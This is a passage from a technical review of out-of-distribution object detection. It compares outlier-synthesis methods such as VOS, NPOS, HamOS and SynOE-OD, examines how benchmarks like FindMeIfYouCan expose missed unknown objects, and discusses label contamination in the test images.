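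HamOS also addresses the cross-class objection with its own check. At each new position, it estimates the density of every known class, including those other than the two that define the path, and rejects the position if the highest of these densities is much greater than at the starting midpoint.

The table gives the average FPR95 over several sets of unknown images. The first two rows come from *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis*, the next two from Du, and the last three from Li and Zhang.

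| Known classes | Network | VOS | NPOS | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | CLIP | 19.16 | 5.76 | |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CLIP | 43.24 | 37.93 | |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet-34 | 49.02 | 44.00 | 38.76 (Dream-OOD) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 73.98 | 46.68 | 40.31 (Dream-OOD) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 42.37 | 14.39 | 10.48 (HamOS) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 58.55 | 51.41 | 46.68 (HamOS) |
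| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 45.96 | 50.41 | 44.59 (HamOS) |

NPOS has a lower FPR95 than VOS in six of the seven rows, by 5 to 28 points, and VOS is better in the last row. On 100 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34, VOS also has a slightly higher AUROC (90.03 against 89.04). The VOS figure for CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 21 points, so the large gap in that row is weak evidence about a typical run.

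Li and Zhang report that HamOS outperforms NPOS by 27.17% on CIFAR-10. This is again a relative improvement, and the absolute difference is 3.9 points. On 1,000 ImageNet classes, HamOS outperforms VOS by 1.4 points.

Part of that lead comes from the features, because HamOS trains with CIDER, a loss that clusters each class on a sphere. A classifier trained with CIDER and no outliers has an FPR95 of 16.28 on CIFAR-10, 49.64 on CIFAR-100 and 46.31 on ImageNet. HamOS, which adds outliers and an ordinary classification loss, lowers these figures by 5.8, 3.0 and 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, CIDER alone does better than both VOS and NPOS.

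Dream-OOD has a similar result for simple noise. Replacing its boundary sampling with Gaussian noise added to the class-name embeddings raised FPR95 on the 100 ImageNet classes from 38.76 to 41.35, still below the values for VOS and NPOS. Like NPOS, both newer methods have results only for image classifiers, so their gains are untested on the boxes of an object detector.

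## What the benchmark measures and what it misses

Most detector results so far come from the benchmark that Du and colleagues released with VOS. A box's label depends only on which dataset its image comes from. Boxes on VOC or BDD100K test images count as known objects, and boxes on COCO or OpenImages images count as unknown.

The test does not check whether predicted boxes match labelled objects. If a detector mistakes a tree in a BDD100K frame for a truck, the box still counts as a known object, and flagging it as unknown makes the result worse. A box on a bare wall in a COCO photograph counts as an unknown object. If the detector draws no box around an unknown object, that object affects neither FPR95 nor AUROC.

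Two detectors can have the same FPR95 but flag very different numbers of unknown objects. Suppose the test images contain 100 unknown objects. One detector boxes 60 of them and accepts 24 of those as known, while another boxes 10 and accepts 4. Both have an FPR95 of 40%, but the first flags 36 unknown objects, while the second flags only 6 and overlooks 90.

### Images without a single box

Montoya and colleagues built a revised benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, to show such differences. They first counted the original test images on which Faster R-CNN, using Du and colleagues' published weights, draws no box.

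| Training set | Detector | COCO images without a box (%) | OpenImages images without a box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Plain | 35.81 | 27.43 |
| VOC | VOS | 32.58 | 24.08 |
| BDD100K | Plain | 45.27 | 59.23 |
| BDD100K | VOS | 40.43 | 53.72 |

The plain BDD100K detector's results on OpenImages come from only about 720 of 1,761 images, because it draws no boxes in the rest. VOS leaves fewer images without a box in all four comparisons, but the original measures don't reflect this. The VOC detector boxes something in more images, probably because its classes include animals and furniture, which resemble many of the objects in these photographs.

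A detector can draw a box in an image and still overlook an object. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, the detector misses the camels and draws a "car" box elsewhere. FPR95 depends on whether the score flags that box, not on whether the detector found the camels.

### Counting the objects themselves

FindMeIfYouCan adds measures from open-set object detection that use the labelled boxes of the unknown objects. An unknown object counts as found if a box that the system flags as unknown overlaps it with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. It counts as mislabelled if the overlapping box keeps a known class, and as ignored if no box overlaps it enough. With $F$ objects found, $M$ mislabelled and $I$ ignored, and $B$ boxes flagged as unknown in total,

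$$\text{unknown recall}=\frac{F}{F+M+I},\qquad \text{nOSE}=\frac{M}{F+M+I},\qquad \text{unknown precision}=\frac{F}{B}$$

The second measure, normalised open-set error, is new in this benchmark. Earlier work reported only the number of mislabelled objects, which depends on the size of the test set. A fourth measure, the average precision of unknowns, combines precision and recall as mAP does for known classes.

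Suppose there are 200 labelled unknown objects, and a detector flags 9 as unknown, mislabels 4 as known classes and misses 187. If it flags 36 boxes as unknown in total, unknown recall is 4.5%, nOSE is 2% and unknown precision is 25%. FPR95 could still be low, because it does not depend on the 187 missed objects.

Montoya and colleagues also divided the VOC unknowns into two groups. The near group contains objects, such as zebras, foxes, laptops and beds, that resemble a known class, and the far group contains the rest. They call the BDD100K unknowns "farther" because these differ even more from the training images. The table compares the plain detector with VOS, using the energy score for both. All values are percentages.

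| Training set | Unknown objects | FPR95, plain | FPR95, VOS | Unknown recall, plain | Unknown recall, VOS | nOSE, plain | nOSE, VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO, near | 45.5 | 44.6 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 16.0 | 20.5 |
| VOC | COCO, far | 56.2 | 44.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| VOC | OpenImages, near | 57.9 | 60.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 22.3 |
| VOC | OpenImages, far | 52.6 | 49.1 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
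| BDD100K | COCO | 64.4 | 49.1 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 60.3 | 38.5 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On BDD100K, VOS finds about one unknown object in 20. Recall and nOSE together come to only 6.5% on COCO and 6.2% on OpenImages, so almost all the other unknown objects get no box, and no score computed afterwards can recover them.

Most of the boxes that VOS flags as unknown on these images do not match a labelled unknown object. Its unknown precision is 26.7% on COCO and 26.2% on OpenImages, compared with 22.9% and 22.1% for the plain detector. VOS about doubles the plain detector's average precision for unknowns, but only from 0.9% to 1.8% on COCO and from 1.2% to 2.2% on OpenImages.

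On VOC, most of the improvement in FPR95 comes from the far group. VOS mislabels more near unknowns than the plain detector, and on OpenImages it also finds fewer of them. This fits the earlier argument that virtual outliers probably do not resemble the unknown objects closest to the known classes. But each row compares only one trained detector of each kind, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

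### High scores with low recall

On BDD100K, unknown recall averaged over three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR) ranges from about 3% for scores that use the detector's outputs to about 9% for scores that use only its internal features. The higher figure depends heavily on RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector that finds 25.0% of the COCO unknowns and 14.9% of the OpenImages unknowns with a Mahalanobis score. Neither version of Faster R-CNN finds more than 6.3% with any score.

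RT-DETR also has an advantage that can't be seen in the average, because Montoya and colleagues started from a version pre-trained on COCO. COCO's labelled classes include many of the test unknowns, so the model had learned to draw boxes around such objects before it was fine-tuned on BDD100K.

RT-DETR fails to find at least three quarters of unknown objects, even though its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score is nearly perfect, at 5.0% on COCO and 1.1% on OpenImages.

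VOS shows a similar contrast with LaRD, a post-hoc score that Montoya and colleagues adapted for detectors. LaRD pools features from the region proposal network inside each box and measures how well they fit the features of known objects. On the plain BDD100K detector, its FPR95 is 15.8% with COCO unknowns and 8.6% with OpenImages, far lower than that of VOS with the energy score. But VOS finds more unknown objects, with a recall of 4.7% against LaRD's 4.2% on COCO and 5.6% against 3.4% on OpenImages. Applying LaRD to the VOS detector raises recall to 6.0% and 6.3%, so outlier training and a better score can complement each other.

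The old measures still carry some information about recall. Across all the detectors, scores and test sets, Montoya and colleagues found that the old measures correlated with most of the new ones (absolute correlations of 0.56 to 0.70), but not with unknown precision.

The new measures depend on complete labels. If a detector correctly flags an unlabelled lamp, the box counts against its precision. The labels may also include objects that a system does not need to find. A driving system has little reason to box each fork on a dining table, so 5% recall on household photographs does not mean that it would miss 95% of road hazards. All the values also depend on the confidence threshold, since lowering it would let through more boxes to be scored.

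### The aim of VOS

Du and colleagues discuss unknown objects that the detector ignores in an appendix to the VOS paper. They say that they aim to make the detector's boxes trustworthy, and that drawing boxes around unknown objects is outside the paper's focus. Because the number of ignored objects depends on the detector's thresholds, they compare VOS with a plain detector at the same settings. On BDD100K, VOS draws 25% more boxes on unknown objects and rejects 63% more of them.

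This reply fairly describes the task, but the second percentage makes the reduction in false detections look even smaller than the 8% estimated earlier from FPR95. If the plain detector rejects 40 of 100 boxes, about the same rate as the energy score on COCO, VOS would reject 65 of 125, so both would accept 60 as known. This calculation is approximate because Du and colleagues do not state which score they used to count the plain detector's rejections.

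The results from Montoya and colleagues show the same pattern. Trained on BDD100K, VOS finds 57% more unknown objects than the plain detector on COCO and 65% more on OpenImages, while the share it mislabels hardly changes. VOS's main benefit is therefore flagging more unknown objects, which is useful but differs from the stated aim. Du and colleagues do not explain why training on virtual outliers, which have no position in an image, should make the detector draw more boxes.

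### Known objects in the unknown images

The benchmark also assumes that no COCO or OpenImages test image contains a known class. Du and colleagues checked the images by hand, but Montoya and colleagues still found known objects in them. When the known classes are those of VOC, 106 images contain people or parts of people, 142 contain dining tables and 4 contain other known classes. Together these are at most about 9% of the 2,691 test images. The tables were easy to overlook because the labels cover objects such as pizza and forks but not the table beneath them.

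Montoya and colleagues removed far fewer images for BDD100K, which has no furniture classes. They removed only images with people, which reduced the COCO set from 1,880 images to 1,873 and the OpenImages set from 1,761 to 1,695. They measured an FPR95 of 49.1% for VOS on COCO, while the original figure was 44.27%. Removing seven images cannot explain this gap. Differences in how the two groups computed the score are a more likely cause.

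A few images with people in them can still supply many of the boxes, since a detector draws boxes around people more readily than around unknown objects. If the plain BDD100K detector drew a box on all 66 OpenImages pictures with people, those 66 would be about 9% of the pictures with any box. Pictures with cars may also remain, because Montoya and colleagues did not remove them.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, counted boxes rather than images in the same benchmark. They found that around 13% of the objects detected in the supposedly unknown images belong to known classes. One of their example images contains cars. A detector that labels those cars correctly gets a worse FPR95 if it also scores them as known.

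He and colleagues show that this error penalises better detectors more. If an image contains $n$ known objects and the detector finds each with probability $\alpha$, it adds $\alpha n$ false errors on average. With three cars, a detector that finds 80% of them adds an average of 2.4 false errors, and one that finds 95% adds 2.85. This assumes that the score accepts every correctly detected car.

If the 13% applied to the BDD100K detector on OpenImages, a score that accepts 95% of known objects would have an FPR95 of at least 12%, even if it rejected every truly unknown object. The 35.5% that Du and colleagues reported for VOS would correspond to 26.7% on truly unknown objects. RUNA's 9.95% is below the 12% minimum, so either the share of known objects is smaller for its detector, or RUNA flags some real cars and people as unknown, which would improve its FPR95 on this benchmark.

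The images of known objects have the opposite problem, because some also contain unknown objects. He and colleagues found camels and penguins, among others, and boxes on these count as known when the threshold is set. (VOC has the class "bird", so whether a penguin is unknown depends on how broadly one reads that class.) Suppose 3 of 100 boxes surround unknown objects and have the lowest scores. To accept 95 boxes, the threshold rejects these 3 and only 2 of the 97 known objects. It therefore accepts about 98% of known objects instead of 95%, and this looser threshold also accepts more unknown objects.

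### Fewer boxes or more flags

He et al. reduce false detections by changing the detector as well as the score. They fine-tune YOLO detectors on images of objects that share high-level features with the known classes but differ in detail, and train the detectors to treat these objects as background. This lowers the objectness scores of unknown objects, so the detectors draw boxes around fewer of them. Combined with a filter on the remaining boxes, fine-tuning reduces false detections on BDD100K by 88%.

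FPR95 might not reflect a drop in the number of boxes a detector places on unknown objects. If fine-tuning cut these boxes from 1,000 to 200 and the filter accepted 40% in both cases, false detections would fall from 400 to 80, but FPR95 would stay at 40%. Counting false detections directly is therefore a better way to measure this improvement.

However, this training could only lower unknown recall, because the detector learns not to box objects that a filter might have flagged. Which result is safer depends on how the vehicle uses the boxes. He and colleagues worry that a false pedestrian detection could trigger the emergency brake. But if a moose is standing in the road, a box labeled "pedestrian" might make the car stop, whereas without a box the car could hit the moose unless another sensor detects it.

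### Photographs and dashcam frames

In the BDD100K benchmark, known and unknown objects differ in more than class. The known objects come from dashcam video, where many objects are small and distant, while the unknown ones come mostly from photographs composed around a subject. A score could separate the two groups by lighting, sharpness or object size instead of class, and would then do worse on an unknown animal in a dashcam frame.

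The CLIP comparison by Montoya and colleagues does not show how much this matters, because CLIP similarity reflects both content and style. The background test by Lee, Park and Kang, in which no box contains an object, is more direct. VOS was about 13 points from the ideal AUROC on BDD100K, which suggests that the image collection affects its scores to some extent.

STUD's FPR95 was about 25 points higher on nuImages, which consists of driving scenes, than on COCO. Every other method in the main comparison with the same backbone also did worse on nuImages. One would expect this result if the methods partly rely on the difference between photographs and street scenes.

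Differences other than style could also explain the results on nuImages. Unknown objects in a street scene, such as barriers and traffic cones, may resemble road users and signs more than a pizza does. Many of them also appear unlabelled in the BDD100K training frames, and those the detector still boxes may be the ones that look most like a known class. Almost all street scenes contain cars or pedestrians, so overlooked known objects could raise FPR95 there too. The nuImages results are good evidence that scores on COCO overstate performance on the road, but only weak evidence that style is the reason.

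Scoring known objects in the image collections that supply the unknowns would separate these explanations better. When Lee, Park and Kang did this for VOC, the AUROC of VOS hardly changed, so style appears to matter little there. The same test is possible for BDD100K, since COCO also contains cars, buses and traffic lights.

### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

A benchmark of real street scenes with unknown objects avoids much of this difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* uses such scenes to test SynOE-OD, which trains detectors to draw boxes around unknown objects instead of judging boxes afterwards.

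SynOE-OD creates its training images in three steps:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street. The list has 90 entries, including penguins, sofas and cardboard.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion paints one of these objects over a known object or onto an empty patch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, checks the result. It tightens the box around the new object and discards boxes where nothing appeared. If the generator has painted another car in place of a car, the method restores the original image and label.

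The third step is essential. The generator was supposed to replace 9,952 cars with other objects, but 1,307 of the results were still cars. Without tighter boxes, average precision on one set of road obstacles falls from 46.9% to 1.3%.

With the painted unknowns added, the nuImages training set has 10,702 images containing 82,197 known objects and 15,604 synthetic unknowns. SynOE-OD fine-tunes a detector on this set with one extra class for all unknown objects. Adding an extra class made VOS worse, but the outliers in that experiment were feature vectors, which could train only classification. A painted object has a position in the image, so it also teaches the detector where to draw a box.

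The next table compares SynOE-OD with VOS and with a detector trained only on the known classes, all using nuImages. Every box from this last detector counts as a detection of an unknown object. The tests use real road images from RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound. Average precision is the mean over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the precision column is calculated from the published counts of correct and false boxes.

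| Test images | Method | Average precision (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Known classes only | 11.3 | 25.5 | 50 |
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 1.4 | 2.9 | 48 |
| RoadObstacle | SynOE-OD | 47.6 | 85.2 | 50 |
| RoadAnomaly | Known classes only | 2.4 | 60.9 | 6 |
| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 2.2 | 39.8 | 11 |
| RoadAnomaly | SynOE-OD | 25.2 | 57.3 | 26 |
| LostAndFound | Known classes only | 5.4 | 28.7 | 12 |
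| LostAndFound | VOS | 2.1 | 17.3 | 27 |
| LostAndFound | SynOE-OD | 29.8 | 64.6 | 33 |

VOS misses 97% of the objects in RoadObstacle, many of which are small and far away. It does better on RoadAnomaly, a set of web images that often show large animals. On two of the three sets, its recall is well above the 5% or so that Montoya and colleagues measured on photographs, so the low recall on those photographs is partly due to the choice of images and objects. The detector trained only on known classes has higher recall, but this does not show that it recognizes unknown objects better, because it does not separate them from cars.

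The strongest SynOE-OD detectors reach an average precision of 57.6% on RoadObstacle and 29.4% on RoadAnomaly. The best earlier method, which prompts an open-vocabulary detector without further training, reaches 48.5% and 22.7%.

All the SynOE-OD detectors start from weights pre-trained on large labelled collections, so some of the test objects are not entirely new to them. For example, COCO has labels for sheep, and RoadAnomaly includes a flock of sheep. But pre-training alone cannot explain the results, since the same kind of detector reaches only 12.0% on RoadObstacle when trained without synthetic unknowns and 46.4% when trained with a quarter of the synthetic unknowns.

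The method also works for objects outside its list. Twenty of the 90 painted classes occur in the test images, and removing them from training lowers the ResNet-50 detector's score by at most 1.5 points. Labelling matters more than the choice of objects. When the same 20 classes stay in the training images without labels, average precision on RoadAnomaly falls from 26.0% to 20.0%, because the detector learns to treat them as background. Unlabelled objects in ordinary training images probably have the same effect, which would help explain why detectors draw no box around so many unknown objects.

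Training a detector to find unknown objects makes it slightly worse at detecting known ones. With ResNet-50, mAP falls from 40.8% to 38.8%, and bicycles and trailers lose more than 3 points each. Both classes are rare, and SynOE-OD paints over some of their examples.

The source of the training images can also affect the results. LostAndFound and the driving dataset Cityscapes come from the same country and use the same camera setup. Adding painted Cityscapes images to the training set raised average precision on LostAndFound by 3.3 and 4.3 points for the two larger detectors, but lowered it by 1.3 points for ResNet-50. The added images made little difference on the other two test sets.
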